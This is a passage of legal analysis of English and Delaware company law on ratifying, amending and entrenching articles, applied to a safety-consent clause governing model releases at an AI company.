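Founders also have to consider whether members will vote at a meeting or by written resolution. Maitland Chambers' *Maria Puzitskaya & Ors v St Paul's Mews* (2017) describes a company that managed a private street of 30 houses. Its articles gave each member one vote at general meetings, regardless of shareholding. One shareholder held 50 shares and the claimants held 6. After the claimants complained that the company had broken its articles, it circulated a written resolution to delete the provisions they said it had broken. By default, the Act gives each share one vote on a written resolution, so the large shareholder won easily.

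The court refused to extend the one-member-one-vote rule to written resolutions, because the article plainly covered only meetings. The company had adopted the article in 1988, before the Act allowed members to pass written resolutions by majority. The claimants still obtained an order for a meeting, because the company had no validly appointed director. But a safety clause that requires 90% "at a general meeting" could likewise fail to cover written resolutions.

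### When every member agrees

Members who all agree do not need to hold a vote. Kingsway Petrol Station Ltd belonged to two branches of the Jones family, each holding half of its 30,000 shares. Its articles gave the chairman a casting vote, which could decide any dispute between the branches. In March 1967 all the shareholders agreed, without holding a meeting or signing a written resolution, that the chairman should no longer have it. When the two branches later reached deadlock, one of them tried to use the casting vote anyway.

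The Chancery Division in *Cane v Jones* (1980) held that the 1967 agreement had amended the articles, although the statute provided for amendment by a special resolution passed at a meeting. All the shareholders had agreed to it, and it concerned a matter within the company's powers. Gillian Cane, who had since received half the shares from a family trust, could rely on the agreement even though she had not been a party to it.

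Members may also amend articles by going along with a different practice for long enough. The Chancery Division accepted this in *Clarke v Lakha* (2024), which, according to Local Government Lawyer, concerned a company that managed the courtyard of four office units. In a company that small, every member plausibly knew about the practice and accepted it.

*Edwards* limits this idea. The members who paid the higher contributions could not bind the few who refused, so general acquiescence is not enough if somebody objects. A safety trust with one share can therefore prevent an informal amendment, but it should put its objection in writing. If the trust knows that the lab repeatedly releases models without the required consent and never objects, the other shareholders may argue that it has agreed to drop the requirement.

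### Extra votes on particular questions

Some supermajority provisions do not work in England because Parliament has overridden them. Before 1948, many companies had articles that required a three-quarters shareholder vote to remove a director, or did not let shareholders remove one before the end of their term. The Companies Act 1948 allowed shareholders to remove a director by ordinary resolution, whatever the articles provided, and section 168 of the current Act keeps that rule. An English lab therefore cannot protect a safety-minded director simply by requiring a 75% vote for removal.

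A company may be able to protect a director from removal by giving the director extra votes. In *Bushell v Faith* (1970), a company's articles gave extra votes to any director whose removal the shareholders were considering. With three votes per share, a director who held 100 of a company's 300 shares would defeat the other shareholders by 300 votes to 200. The House of Lords held that the article was valid.

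Lord Reid agreed only "with some reluctance", because he thought the article was obviously a device to evade the Act. Lord Upjohn reasoned that Parliament required an ordinary resolution but never told companies how many votes to attach to each share. Lord Donovan added that a small family company might have good reasons to keep family quarrels out of the boardroom. legalguide.ie's *Termination of Office* sets out all three speeches. Lord Morris dissented, and *Removal of Directors Lord Morris' Dissent in Bushell v Faith* argues that the majority left uncertain whether the rule on removal is mandatory.

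Weighted voting suits safety terms rather well. A lab could give a trust one share that carries a single vote on most matters, but enough votes to defeat any resolution to remove the trust's director or change the safety clause. The extra votes would also have to apply to any resolution to abolish them, or the other shareholders could abolish them first and then remove the director or change the clause.

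Neither Lord Donovan nor Lord Upjohn confined the reasoning to small companies, although Lord Donovan's example of a family business leaves room to object that an AI company with many outside investors is nothing like one. Both relied on the freedom Parliament had left shareholders to allocate votes as they pleased.

### What a large enough majority can do

None of this protects a safety term from people who have the votes to amend it and follow the correct procedure. English judges have limited that power, but only loosely.

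The limit comes from *Allen v Gold Reefs of West Africa* (1900). A shareholder named Zuccani had died owing the company money on some partly paid shares. The articles gave the company a lien (a right to treat shares as security for a debt) over partly paid shares, but not over fully paid shares, which only Zuccani held. The company passed a special resolution extending the lien to fully paid shares, and the Court of Appeal upheld it even though only his estate suffered. Lord Lindley said that shareholders must use the power to amend "bona fide for the benefit of the company as a whole".

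In 1920 a judge read this as letting the court decide whether an amendment really benefited the company. The Court of Appeal rejected that approach in *Shuttleworth v Cox Brothers* in 1927 and asked instead whether reasonable people could have believed that the change was good for the company. Lord Justice Scrutton said that managing companies was not the court's business.

The Privy Council applied the same test to a much larger transfer of power in *Citco Banking Corporation N.V. v. Pusser's Ltd & Anor* (2007). Pusser's, a British Virgin Islands company that sold rum and ran bars and restaurants, needed money. Its chairman, Charles Tobias, controlled just under 28% of the shares. He told the other shareholders that investors and bankers would support the company only if he had firm control, and that he would not leave his family's loans in the company otherwise. He proposed to convert 200,000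 of his shares into a new class with 50 votes each.

The annual meeting approved the proposal on 4 March 1994, but the vote was ineffective because the company had not given notice of a special resolution and fewer than three-quarters of the votes were in favour. Twelve days later, after proper notice, a second meeting passed it by 1,125,665 votes to 183,000. Citco, which cast all the votes against, sued.

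The trial judge struck the amendment down because it gave Tobias control that the other shareholders could not take back. The appeal court reversed that decision, and the Privy Council upheld the reversal. Reasonable shareholders could have accepted Tobias's arguments, and he did not have to prove to the judge that they were correct. The law also allowed him to vote for a change that benefited him personally. The resolution would have had 78% support even without the shares he controlled.

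That last ruling on voting is a problem for anyone who relies on section 239, which disregards a founder-director's votes only on ratification. If the founder holds 75% of the shares and proposes to delete the term for the future, all those votes count.

A resolution to delete a safety term would probably pass the *Citco* test easily. The directors could say that the committee's veto delays products and discourages investors, and reasonable shareholders might well believe them. The test concerns the benefit to the company and does not require shareholders to consider whether the public would be less safe. Anyone who challenges the amendment has the burden of proof.

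In *Citco*, Tobias's 200,000 new shares carried 10 million votes, while all the other shares and warrants carried about 1.7 million. This gave Tobias about 85% of the votes, enough to pass any later special resolution alone. An AI company's shareholders could give their founder the same power to raise money, without discussing safety. The founder could then delete a safety term that needed only a 75% vote to change, subject to the requirement of good faith. The extra votes would not be enough if changing the term also required the consent of an independent trust that was a member.

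## Excusing one breach and changing the rule: where the line falls

Under both English views, the holder of 51 votes in the 100-vote example cannot delete the safety clause. The views differ on whether 51 votes can excuse one release that has already broken the clause. If 51 votes are enough for that, the holder may never need the 24 more required to delete it.

The leading cases concern loans, directors' pay and family quarrels. None involves directors who ignored a committee's veto and shareholders who then forgave them, so a court facing those facts would have to reason by analogy.

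### Borrowing above the limit

In March 1877 the Privy Council decided *Irvine v Union Bank of Australia*, which the University of Exeter's *Catalogue of Privy Council Papers* lists as an appeal from Rangoon. A company's articles barred its directors from owing more than half of its paid-up capital. Shareholders had paid in £17,100, so the limit was £8,550. The company's own borrowing had no limit, and the shareholders could raise the directors' limit at a general meeting if half of all the votes in the company were in favour.

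According to Mr Justice Kania (1935) in *T.R. Pratt (Bombay) Ltd. vs E.D. Sassoon And Co. Ltd. And Anr*, the directors obtained letters of credit from the bank for £10,000 in 1867 and £5,000 in 1868, and a half-yearly meeting approved a report that disclosed both. In 1869 the directors renewed the larger letter and took out another for £5,000, which the shareholders never approved. The bank advanced the money in dispute in February 1871. It later claimed £15,296, including interest, from the company's mortgaged property, but the Privy Council allowed it only £8,550 plus interest.

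The judges also said that shareholders could ratify this kind of breach, in which directors exceed their authority, at an extraordinary meeting called for that purpose with proper notice. Ratification required only a majority of the shareholders present, not of all shareholders.

That last point helps the holder of 51 votes a good deal. In a company with 100 votes, raising the directors' limit would have taken 50. If holders of 60 votes attended a meeting to ratify a loan, 31 would have been enough. The shareholders could therefore ratify a loan without enough votes to raise the limit. The judges did not need this reasoning to decide the appeal, since no such meeting had ratified the loans of 1871. But Wedderburn (1957), in *Shareholders' Rights and the Rule in Foss v. Harbottle*, cites the case as authority on ratification by ordinary majority.

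*Irvine* also gives the minority some support, because the shareholders' approval of one loan in 1868 did not authorize the directors to borrow again. The approval therefore did not cover the money that the bank advanced in 1871, even though part of it came under a renewal of the same letter of credit.

### A contract approved afterwards

The Court of Appeal drew the same line more explicitly in *Grant v United Kingdom Switchback Railways* (1888). The directors had committed the company to a transaction in which all but one of them had a personal interest, although the articles barred directors from voting on such transactions. A general meeting then approved and adopted the transaction by ordinary resolution, and the court refused an injunction to stop it.

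The objecting shareholder argued that the meeting had in effect altered the articles by ordinary resolution. Lord Justice Cotton disagreed, because the meeting had adopted one contract, which the company had the power to make. Giving the directors power to make such contracts in future would have altered the articles, which would have required a special resolution.

*Grant* is evidence that a 75% rule on amendment is not enough to prevent ratification. The court let the majority excuse a breach of an article that it could not have deleted on its own. By statute, nearly every article in an English company has the same protection. If that protection always prevented ratification, an ordinary resolution could never cure a breach of the articles.

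Some lawyers find the distinction between excusing one past act and granting a future power hard to accept. For a shareholder who loses the vote, the company has departed from its rule to the same extent whether the majority approved the contract before or after it was signed.

### A salary above the figure in the articles

*Boschoek Proprietary v Fuke* (1906) is the usual authority on the other side. A general meeting had approved a higher salary for a director than the articles allowed, and the judge refused to uphold the vote because the members had not first changed the articles by special resolution.

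The judge excused a mistake about who called the meeting, but not a conflict with the pay fixed in the articles. *Secretarial practice*, a manual of company procedure, cites the case for the point that directors cannot claim their fees free of income tax without a special provision. It also cites the case for the rule that a properly passed resolution is valid even if an irregularly constituted board called the meeting.

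One way to reconcile *Boschoek* with *Grant* is to distinguish continuing breaches from finished ones. The contract in *Grant* was a single act, but the higher salary in *Boschoek* would have put the company in breach of its articles every month. On that reading, *Boschoek* prevents a majority from approving a continuing departure from the articles but lets it forgive a breach that is over.

Perhaps a better explanation is that the two articles restricted different people. In *Grant* the article restricted how directors voted, and the members could have approved the contract themselves from the start. In *Boschoek* the article fixed what the company could pay, and an ordinary resolution could not have authorised more at any stage. This suggests testing whether the same majority could have properly authorised the act beforehand. If it could, it can ratify the act afterwards, and Lord Justice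 Mellish's point about futile litigation applies.

*Irvine* does not fit the test perfectly, because a majority of those present might not have been enough to raise the borrowing limit. But the article on raising the limit gave directors a wider power from then on. The Privy Council may have thought approving one loan was a smaller decision, which the article did not cover.

### Decisions reserved to a larger majority

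The test works well where the articles give a decision to the members but require more than a simple majority. In the High Court of Australia's *Grant v John Grant and Sons Proprietary Limited* (1950), two branches of a family fought over a Sydney building company. The articles required an extraordinary resolution, which takes a larger majority than an ordinary one, to increase the number of directors. William Grant's side won a vote to increase the number with about 54% (33,198 votes to 28,398) and elected two of his daughters. The new board then issued shares to the daughters and made William managing director.

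Three of the five judges held that the elections were void and that the share issues and William's appointment failed too. A second vote by the same 54% would have had the same defect as the first. The Chief Justice dissented. Mr Justice Fullagar agreed that the company had broken the article, but would have upheld what the board did afterwards under rules that validate directors' acts despite a defect in their appointment.

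Requiring a larger majority does not always protect a minority that stays quiet. In the *Magdalena Steam Navigation* case (1860), which Kania describes, a company could authorise certain borrowing only at a meeting representing two-thirds of the shareholders by number and value. A meeting that fell short of two-thirds authorised it anyway. The company used the money to pay its debts, reported the loans each year and paid interest for two years before it was wound up. The court held that the company had issued the debentures improperly, but that it was too late to dispute them.

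The result in *Magdalena* is hard to reconcile with *Edwards v Halliwell*, where payment without objection did not replace a two-thirds vote. This may be because the members who sued in *Edwards* had refused to pay, whereas the *Magdalena* shareholders had acquiesced. It may also be because the *Magdalena* lenders had handed over money that the company had spent. An investor who opposes a lab's release should therefore object before customers have paid for the model.

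### A veto that belongs to someone else

A committee's veto falls between a limit on directors and a decision reserved to a larger majority. The holder of 51 votes will argue that the veto restricts the board, like the borrowing limit in *Irvine*, so the members can ratify what the board did without authority. The 75-vote rule applies only to changing the clause, and under *Grant* such a rule does not by itself prevent ratification.

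An investor can reply that the shareholders had no power to authorise the release. Unlike the borrowing limit, which left the final decision with the members, the consent clause leaves it with the committee. In *Salmon* the House of Lords would not let a simple majority authorise a transaction that a managing director had vetoed. If a simple majority could not have authorised the release beforehand, it would be strange if it could make the release proper afterwards just because the directors had broken the rule.

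The investor has the stronger argument, though no court has decided the question. If the shareholders could adopt any act that the committee had blocked, a board with a friendly majority would do best to skip the committee. The main obstacle is the Privy Council's remark in *Irvine* that shareholders could forgive a breach of the limit by a smaller vote than they needed to raise it. A judge who wanted to uphold the release could rely on that remark.

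The investor has an argument even under the well-known cases on majority rule. Payne quotes the statement in *Beatty* that a majority's resolution binds the minority unless the company's charter contains "some provision to the contrary". A veto could be such a provision. Founders can remove most of the doubt by stating that no shareholders' resolution, before or after a release, can replace the committee's consent.

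### Validity, liability and the next release

Baxter (1983), in *The Role of the Judge in Enforcing Shareholder Rights*, complains that lawyers use "ratify" to mean almost anything. A vote on a release might have any of three separate effects: making the release valid, freeing the directors from liability or suspending the clause for next time.

Payne notes that courts generally assume that one ordinary resolution both validates the act and releases the directors from liability. Under the Companies Act 1985, however, if directors acted outside the company's stated purposes, shareholders needed one special resolution to let the company rely on the act against an outsider and a separate one to release the directors. The 2006 Act does not repeat that requirement, so an investor in a lab that had ignored a stated safety purpose could no longer invoke it.

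Section 40 of the *Companies Act 2006* largely determines whether a company's dealings with outsiders are valid. If a person deals with a company in good faith, the law treats the directors' power to bind the company as free of any limitation in its constitution. The outsider does not have to check the articles. A court presumes good faith unless somebody proves otherwise, and knowing that the directors exceeded their powers does not by itself prove bad faith.

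The bank in *Irvine* would have a much stronger case today. The Privy Council expected it to have read the borrowing limit and checked the public register for a resolution raising it. A hospital that buys access to a lab's model in good faith can now hold the lab to the contract even if the safety committee never consented and the shareholders never ratified it.

The section protects the outsider rather than the company, so a lab that wanted to enforce the contract against an unwilling customer might still need ratification. It also preserves the directors' liability for exceeding their powers. If the customer is one of the lab's directors, or a person connected with one, section 41 generally lets the lab set the contract aside unless it has affirmed the contract.

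Under section 40, a member may ask a court to stop directors before they exceed their powers, but not if the company would only be carrying out a legal obligation it had already taken on. A board could try to exploit this by first promising a customer the model, then treating the release as performance of the contract. Founders can require the committee's consent before the company makes any such promise. That would put the directors in breach earlier and let an alert shareholder challenge the contract before the directors sign it, but it would not defeat the rights of a customer who dealt with the company in good faith.

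### Is the breach a wrong to each member?

Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether breaking the consent clause wrongs each shareholder personally or is only an irregularity in the company's internal affairs. If it is a personal wrong, it is harder to see how a simple majority can forgive it on everyone's behalf. If it is only an irregularity, a majority that can cure it can also end the dispute over it.

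Wedderburn gave members the widest protection. He read *Salmon* as a case in which a member, suing as a member, made the company keep to its articles, even though this indirectly enforced his veto as managing director. On that reading, an ordinary shareholder could insist that a lab respect its safety committee, even if the committee's members held no shares and had no claim of their own under the articles.

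In 1978, R. J. Smith's test was whether the member was personally affected. According to Baxter, Smith would let members sue over an irregular resolution that raised their own subscriptions, but not over one about spending the company's money. A safety clause would probably fail this test, because a dangerous release causes a shareholder no direct loss. Baxter was not convinced that the test worked even for subscriptions, since an increase affects all members equally.

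The textbook writer Robert Pennington used a similar test, which the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa quoted in *Communicare v Khan* (2012). A court is inclined to find a personal right only if the member has "a special interest" in the provision, beyond the interest every member has in the company following its constitution. A safety trust with one share and a right to appoint committee members could probably meet this test, but an investment fund with 5% would find it harder.

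Smith also questioned why, on Wedderburn's view, a vote by other members should remove a member's personal right to reject an unauthorised act. Baxter suggests that the right may be only a right to take part in the collective decision about ratification. This would explain *Irvine* and *Grant*, where the members made that decision at a general meeting. It also supports the special-majority exception, because a member with a right to a 75% decision has not received it if the company accepts 51%.

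Fredman (1979), in *The Company Constitution as a Contract with Emphasis on the Outsider Rule*, treats the disagreement as a clash between two principles, contrasting an earlier view that a majority may ratify some of its own breaches of the articles with a later view that it may not. English judges have never fully chosen between them. It is safer for a safety clause not to depend on Wedderburn's theory. An investor has a stronger argument if the articles themselves prevent a simple majority from making the decision.

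### Five resolutions for the holder of 51 votes

Assume the company in the 100-vote example is English and the holder of 51 votes is neither a director nor connected with one, so section 239 does not exclude those votes. The holder proposes five resolutions, and every other investor votes against them.

The first resolution ratifies the release. Customers who dealt in good faith can already enforce their contracts, and the clause stays in the articles whatever happens. It is arguable whether 51 votes can make the release proper within the company. *Irvine* and *Grant* support the holder, but *Salmon* supports the investors, who probably have the better case.

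Even if ratification is possible, the shareholders have to know what they are ratifying. In the Bombay case, every year the shareholders had approved balance sheets that showed a loan above the directors' limit. Kania held that they had not ratified the excess, because nobody had told them that the directors lacked authority. The company still had to repay the lender, since it had used the money in its business. So a vote to approve an annual report that mentions the new model would not be enough. The notice of the meeting should state that the committee had not consented.

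The second resolution frees the directors from liability. The holder has a stronger case here, because the directors' duty to follow the articles is a duty to the company, and section 239 lets members ratify a breach of duty by ordinary resolution. An investor could still argue that a simple majority cannot ratify the breach of a veto. But Payne describes *Smith v Croft (No 2)*, in which Mr Justice Knox separated ratification from the decision to sue. He thought an independent group of shareholders could decide against a claim even if the company could not ratify the act. The directors may therefore escape liability even though the release remains a breach.

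If the second resolution is valid, it probably binds people who buy shares later, so they couldn't sue the old board over the breach. Payne thinks the better view is that ratification extinguishes the claim, rather than just preventing the current shareholders from pursuing it.

The third resolution, which waives the committee's consent for the next model only, fails. The holder cannot call it ratification, because the act has not happened yet, and under *Salmon* a simple majority cannot authorise what a veto blocks. Even 75 votes would not be enough to waive the rule without amending it, because under *Hampson* the members must change the rule before they act against it. With 75 votes, they could amend the clause to exempt one named model. The committee can also consent to the next release if the board asks.

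The fourth resolution fails even more plainly, because it waives consent for all future models and would leave the clause in the articles without effect. Cotton's reasoning in *Grant* applies almost exactly, since he said that giving directors a power for the future would alter the articles.

The fifth resolution deletes the clause. It fails with 51 votes and passes with 75, subject to the loose requirement of good faith. Deletion would not cure the earlier release, but it would take away much of an investor's reason to sue, because the board could release the same model again the next day.

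### Forgiving every release

The holder of 51 votes might give up on the third and fourth resolutions and keep passing the first two. For example, the board releases a model without consent in March, the shareholders forgive it in April, and the same thing happens in June and September. Each resolution covers only a past release, but together they may achieve what the fourth resolution could not.

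A court that looked only at form would uphold each vote for the same reasons as the first. But the facts of *Irvine* suggest some limit, since the shareholders' approval of the borrowing in 1868 did not authorise the borrowing that followed. Each release is a new breach and needs its own vote. Until that vote, the directors are exposed to liability, and they may worry that the holder will sell the shares or stop supporting them.

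A court has stronger grounds to intervene if the directors know in advance that their breach will be ratified. If the holder has promised to ratify whatever the board releases, the later votes are a formality and the promise is a waiver of future breaches. Emails or board minutes could prove such a promise, and a pattern of ratification might also prove it after the third or fourth release. *Boschoek* would then be the closer comparison, because the company would have made a continuing practice of departing from its articles.

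Smith observed that judges seem more willing to intervene before a breach than after it. Baxter reports Smith's explanation that nobody can ratify a future event. An investor who goes to court before the fourth release can therefore point out that there is no breach yet to forgive, instead of having to argue afterwards about what a majority may forgive.

Investors do not necessarily lose the right to enforce a clause by tolerating earlier breaches. In the *John Grant* case, the company's articles required members who wanted to transfer shares to offer them first to the other members. Henry Grant ignored this requirement in 1940, and William did not object. When William later did the same, Henry sued, and the majority of the High Court of Australia still enforced the article against William. Fullagar would have refused to correct the share register, partly because Henry had gone along with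 the earlier breach. An investor who voted to forgive the March release may face a similar objection in September.

Founders can prevent most of this in the articles. A clause could require 75% or 90% of the votes to ratify any breach of the safety term, instead of the ordinary resolution that is enough under section 239. The clause would need its own protection from amendment, and it would have to cover settlements, or the board could release the claim itself.

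### After the model is out

Ratification developed for acts that a court could still reverse or refuse to enforce. The members in *Hogg* could have left the new shares invalid, and a company that does not ratify a contract can sometimes avoid it. But once a lab has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, no vote or court order will retrieve every copy, so whether the release was valid makes little practical difference outside the company.

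The directors' liability still matters, but perhaps less than it seems. The company's claim is mainly for its own loss, and a profitable release may have caused none. A court could measure the cost of a fine, a lawsuit or a lost customer more easily than a small increase in the chance of a disaster.

Much more remains to be decided if the lab has kept the weights and sells access through its own servers, because it can still withdraw the model. The wording of the clause then matters. If it forbids the company to "release" a model without consent, the breach may have been complete on the first day, and a valid ratification would cover it. If it forbids the company to "make a model available", each further day of service is arguably a new breach, which an earlier vote does not excuse.

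The committee might also consent after the release. Payne accepts that a board can ratify the act of a director who exceeded powers the board had given. By analogy, the committee is a more natural body than the shareholders to cure the lack of its own consent, and late approval could at least allow the lab to keep the model running. But if the clause requires consent beforehand, late approval would not make the first release comply with the articles. If the majority can replace the committee's members, it may be able to get that approval without a ratification vote, so founders who protect the clause also need to protect appointments to the committee.

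## How Delaware law decides the question

If the company with 100 votes were a Delaware corporation, its investors could not simply cite *Edwards v Halliwell*, because Delaware has no doctrine called the special-majority exception. A judge there would look at how the statute lets a company amend its charter, whether the unauthorised release was void or only voidable, and what vote the law requires to cure it. For claims against the directors, the judge would also consider whether the stockholders who forgave them stood to gain personally. Delaware law often gives the same answers as English law, but the differences matter to anyone drafting a safety term.

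### Changing the charter

Section 242(b)(1) of the Delaware Code, in *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, sets out how a company amends its charter. The board proposes the amendment, holders of "a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote thereon" approve it, and the company files it with the state to bring it into effect.

In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.*, an opinion of Delaware's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, Laster (2026) quotes a 1996 ruling that stockholders may not act on a charter amendment until the board has. A holder of 80 votes out of 100 therefore cannot delete a safety clause that the directors want to keep without first replacing them. In England, the same holder could call a meeting and pass a special resolution against the directors' wishes. A Delaware board can also abandon an amendment after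 the stockholders have approved it, if the board's resolution reserved the right to do so.

The class vote in section 242(b)(2) protects a safety trust that holds a special share with the right to appoint directors, because no amendment can remove that right without the trust's vote. A safety committee that owns no shares has no class vote. Ordinary investors probably have no class vote on removing the committee's veto either, because the Fox ruling suggests that their interest in the veto is not a special right of their shares.

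Section 102(b)(4) permits supermajority provisions, which Laster notes can go as far as requiring a unanimous vote. Under section 242(b)(4), such a requirement "shall not be altered, amended or repealed except by such greater vote", so Delaware founders, unlike English founders, do not have to entrench it separately.

However, section 242(b)(4) protects only voting requirements, so it doesn't cover a requirement that an outside committee consent. If the charter in the 100-vote example had no 75-vote clause, a willing board and the holder of 51 votes could delete the committee's veto. In England, the *Companies Act* would still require 75%. A charter that doesn't set a threshold therefore gives the minority less protection in Delaware than in England.

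Founders of Delaware companies also need to state any higher voting requirement clearly. In *Centaur Partners v National Intergroup* (1990), the Delaware Supreme Court said it would enforce a supermajority provision only if the wording was clear and unambiguous, because such provisions take power away from the majority. Lawmakers took a similar approach in section 242(d), which generally lets a company whose shares trade on a stock exchange increase the number of shares it may issue if more votes are cast for the increase than against it, unless the charter expressly requires more.

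In *Salama v Simon*, before the Delaware Courts, a charter allowed such increases by a majority of all the outstanding voting power, and the parties disagreed about whether this displaced the lower standard. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* added a paragraph, in force since August 2026, under which common wording of this kind does not displace that standard and the charter has to opt out expressly.

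Issuing new shares can weaken a supermajority provision without changing its text. Suppose the 75-vote requirement is written as 75% of all votes, and investors with 26 of the 100 votes can block deletion of the safety clause. If the company issues 20 new votes to an ally of the majority holder, the total rises to 120 and the threshold to 90. The other stockholders then have 94 votes, enough to delete the clause without the investors. A court could intervene if the directors issued the shares for that purpose, but the investors would have to prove the purpose.

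### Void and voidable acts

A void act has no legal effect from the start, and under the traditional rule neither a later vote nor a court can validate it. A voidable act is effective until a court annuls it. Until then, the company can ratify it, and a challenger may lose by waiting too long (a defence called laches) or by going along with it (acquiescence).

The Delaware Supreme Court distinguished void acts from voidable ones in *Michelson v Duncan* (1979). Directors had granted stock options that went beyond the company's option plan, and the stockholders later approved the grants. The court said that acts are voidable if they serve the company but exceed the managers' authority, so a majority could ratify them. Fraud, gifts and waste of the company's assets were void. Only a unanimous vote could excuse waste, so the claim that the options had wasted the company's money survived.

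*Michelson* helps the holder of 51 votes, because a board that releases a model without the committee's consent has exceeded its authority, but the release may well have been in the company's interest. However, a majority of the stockholders could have authorised the option grants in *Michelson* themselves, whereas the safety clause leaves the decision to release a model to the committee.

The Delaware Supreme Court was much stricter twelve years later, in 1990. STAAR Surgical's board had issued preferred stock to its chief executive, Waggoner, in return for his guaranteeing the company's debts. The stock carried extra votes and was convertible into common stock. Waggoner later used the votes to replace the board. The court held that the extra votes were void because the charter did not let the board create them.

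Waggoner then claimed the right to vote the common stock that came from the conversion. In *STAAR Surgical v Waggoner* (1991) the court held that the preferred stock was void because the directors had never formally adopted the documents that created it, so the common stock was void too. Waggoner had taken on risk for the company, but the court held that it could not revive void stock on grounds of fairness. If a release without consent were void in this sense, neither 51 votes nor 75 could ratify it.

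In *Holifield v XRI* (2023), the court had to decide whether people can choose this result by contract. XRI was a limited liability company (LLC), a type of business whose owners can write most of its rules. Gregory Holifield, an owner, moved his ownership units into another company to obtain a loan. XRI's agreement required board approval for this and made an unapproved transfer "void". XRI's lawyers concluded in May 2019 that Holifield had broken the agreement, but XRI did nothing for eighteen months.

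Laster, who was also the trial judge in *Holifield*, would have ruled that XRI had acquiesced. But an earlier decision had held that the word "void" in an LLC agreement excludes defences such as acquiescence, and the Delaware Supreme Court refused to overrule it. The court emphasised that LLCs have more freedom of contract than corporations do.

The word "void" in a safety clause does not necessarily make every breach incurable. In 2021 the legislature let the people whose approval an LLC agreement required cure the LLC's own void acts. According to Laster, in 2025 it ended the ability to make acts incurably void by contract. Corporations already had a statutory cure.

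### The Moelis decision

The most important recent case concerns a contract that gave a founder control over a board. Moelis & Company, an investment bank, had agreed with its founder's companies not to take eighteen kinds of action without their approval. These included borrowing more than $20 million, adopting an annual budget, appointing senior officers and amending the charter. A pension fund sued, and the Court of Chancery held that most of the agreement was void because only a charter could restrict the board so heavily.

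The Delaware Supreme Court reversed this on 20 January 2026, in an opinion by Justice Traynor (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The court asked whether there were "no lawful means" by which the company could have achieved the same arrangement, and did not decide whether the agreement itself was lawful. Moelis could have put the approval rights in its charter, so the agreement was at most voidable. The fund sued almost nine years after the company signed the agreement, which was too late.

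Laster calls this test "hypothetical legal significance." Under it, an act is voidable rather than void if the company could have reached the same result by some lawful route, even one it never tried. Laster thinks a court applying this test would decide *STAAR* differently today, because the board could have issued valid stock by following the proper steps. Laster also doubts that the older statements in *Michelson* about fraud, gifts and waste are still good law. The Delaware Supreme Court applied its new ruling in May in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner*, after the stockholder conceded that the disputed provisions were voidable rather than void.

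The decision supports two opposing arguments about the release of a model. The holder of 51 votes can argue that the release was voidable because the company had lawful ways to make it: the board could have obtained the committee's consent, or 75 votes could have changed the clause. An investor can reply that, under the same opinion, "acts specifically prohibited by the corporation's charter" are still void if no implied authority can reasonably be found for them.

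These two passages are hard to reconcile, because a company can amend almost any prohibition out of its charter. If that possibility always made a breach voidable, almost no act would be void for violating the charter. A release that breaches a consent clause is probably voidable, because the clause allows releases with consent. The argument that a release is void is stronger if the charter bans that type of model outright.

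Even so, 51 votes cannot necessarily ratify a voidable release. The court adopted an earlier explanation that companies can ratify voidable acts because they could lawfully do them "in the appropriate manner". For this release, the appropriate manner was with the committee's consent. The main danger for the investors is delay, because if they know about the release and do nothing, they may lose a case they would have won by suing promptly.

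The decision also makes safety vetoes more secure. A 2004 case had suggested that a charter might not be able to limit the board's "core" powers, such as its role in mergers and charter amendments. Some lawyers also believed that anyone who took over a director's power had to take on a director's duties to the company. That would have been a problem for a safety committee, which exists to refuse some profitable releases. Laster reads *Moelis* as implicitly rejecting both ideas, but the Delaware Supreme Court did not discuss them at any length, so a later court could still revive them.

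### Curing a defective act

Sections 204 and 205 of the *General Corporation Law* give companies a formal way to repair acts that were void or voidable because nobody properly authorised them. Lawmakers adopted them in response to cases like *STAAR*. Under section 204 the board can ratify a defective act retroactively by passing a resolution that identifies the act, its date and what was wrong with its authorisation. The stockholders must also vote if the act required their approval when the company took it, or would require it when the board ratifies it.

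The voting threshold for ratification is Delaware law's closest equivalent to the English special-majority exception. Ratification requires the vote that applies to that type of act at the time of ratification. If the charter required a larger vote when the company originally acted, ratification requires that larger vote.

If a charter allows a release only with 75 votes and the board proceeds with 60, it cannot later cure the release with another 60, just as the vehicle builders' union could not replace its two-thirds ballot with its delegates' approval. Nor can stockholders lower the requirement to 51 and then ratify the release, because the section applies the rule in force when the release took place. This deals with the two-step evasion that worried Sir Raymond Evershed in *Edwards*, whether or not anybody sues.

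Section 204 also preserves any requirement for the approval of "specified directors" or "specified stockholders". If the safety committee consists of directors, or if a trust that holds a share has the veto, the company still needs the committee's or trust's approval to cure the breach. The trust loses this protection if it stops being a stockholder. Section 204 does not mention approvals from people who are neither directors nor stockholders, so a board might argue that it can ratify a release without them.

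The outsiders have a good answer in *Nguyen v View* (2017). Paul Nguyen, a founder who held most of View's common stock, consented to a round of financing and then withdrew his consent in time. The company went ahead and raised about $500 million over this and later rounds. After an arbitrator ruled that the first round was invalid, View tried to ratify it under section 204. The Court of Chancery held that the section was meant for acts the company had failed to authorise properly, and did not cover an act that a stockholder whose consent was required had deliberately rejected.

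Lawmakers amended section 204 the next year to remove the suggestion that such an act could never qualify. But under the official explanation of the amendment, the court can still refuse to validate an act if someone deliberately withheld a required consent. A board that forgot to ask for its safety committee's consent therefore has a much better chance of curing the defect than a board whose committee refused.

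Section 205 lets the Court of Chancery review the ratification of an act or validate the act directly. The judge may consider whether the directors believed at the time that they were complying with the charter, whether people relied on the act, and who would be harmed if the court upheld it or refused to. A board that knowingly bypassed the committee would have trouble showing that it believed it was complying, but it might show reliance by pointing to customers who had built products on the model. Stockholders generally have 120 days to challenge a ratification.

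As Laster points out, the company must actually have attempted the act before it can use these sections. They cannot authorise a future release.

### When stockholders approve what the directors did

Curing the release does not settle whether the directors broke their duties. On that question, Delaware courts use "ratification" more narrowly than English courts do. In *Gantler v Stephens* (2009), the directors of First Niles Financial turned down a sale of the company and proposed a charter amendment that would convert small shareholdings into preferred stock. The stockholders approved the amendment, and the directors argued that this excused any breach.

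The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. It confined ratification to votes that the law does not require, and held that stockholders ratify only the conduct they are specifically asked to approve. The law required the First Niles vote to amend the charter, so the vote did not also ratify the directors' decision. The court added that ratification usually changes how a judge reviews the directors' decision and does not extinguish the claim. The judge applies the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors were properly informed and acted in good faith, and so rarely finds against them.

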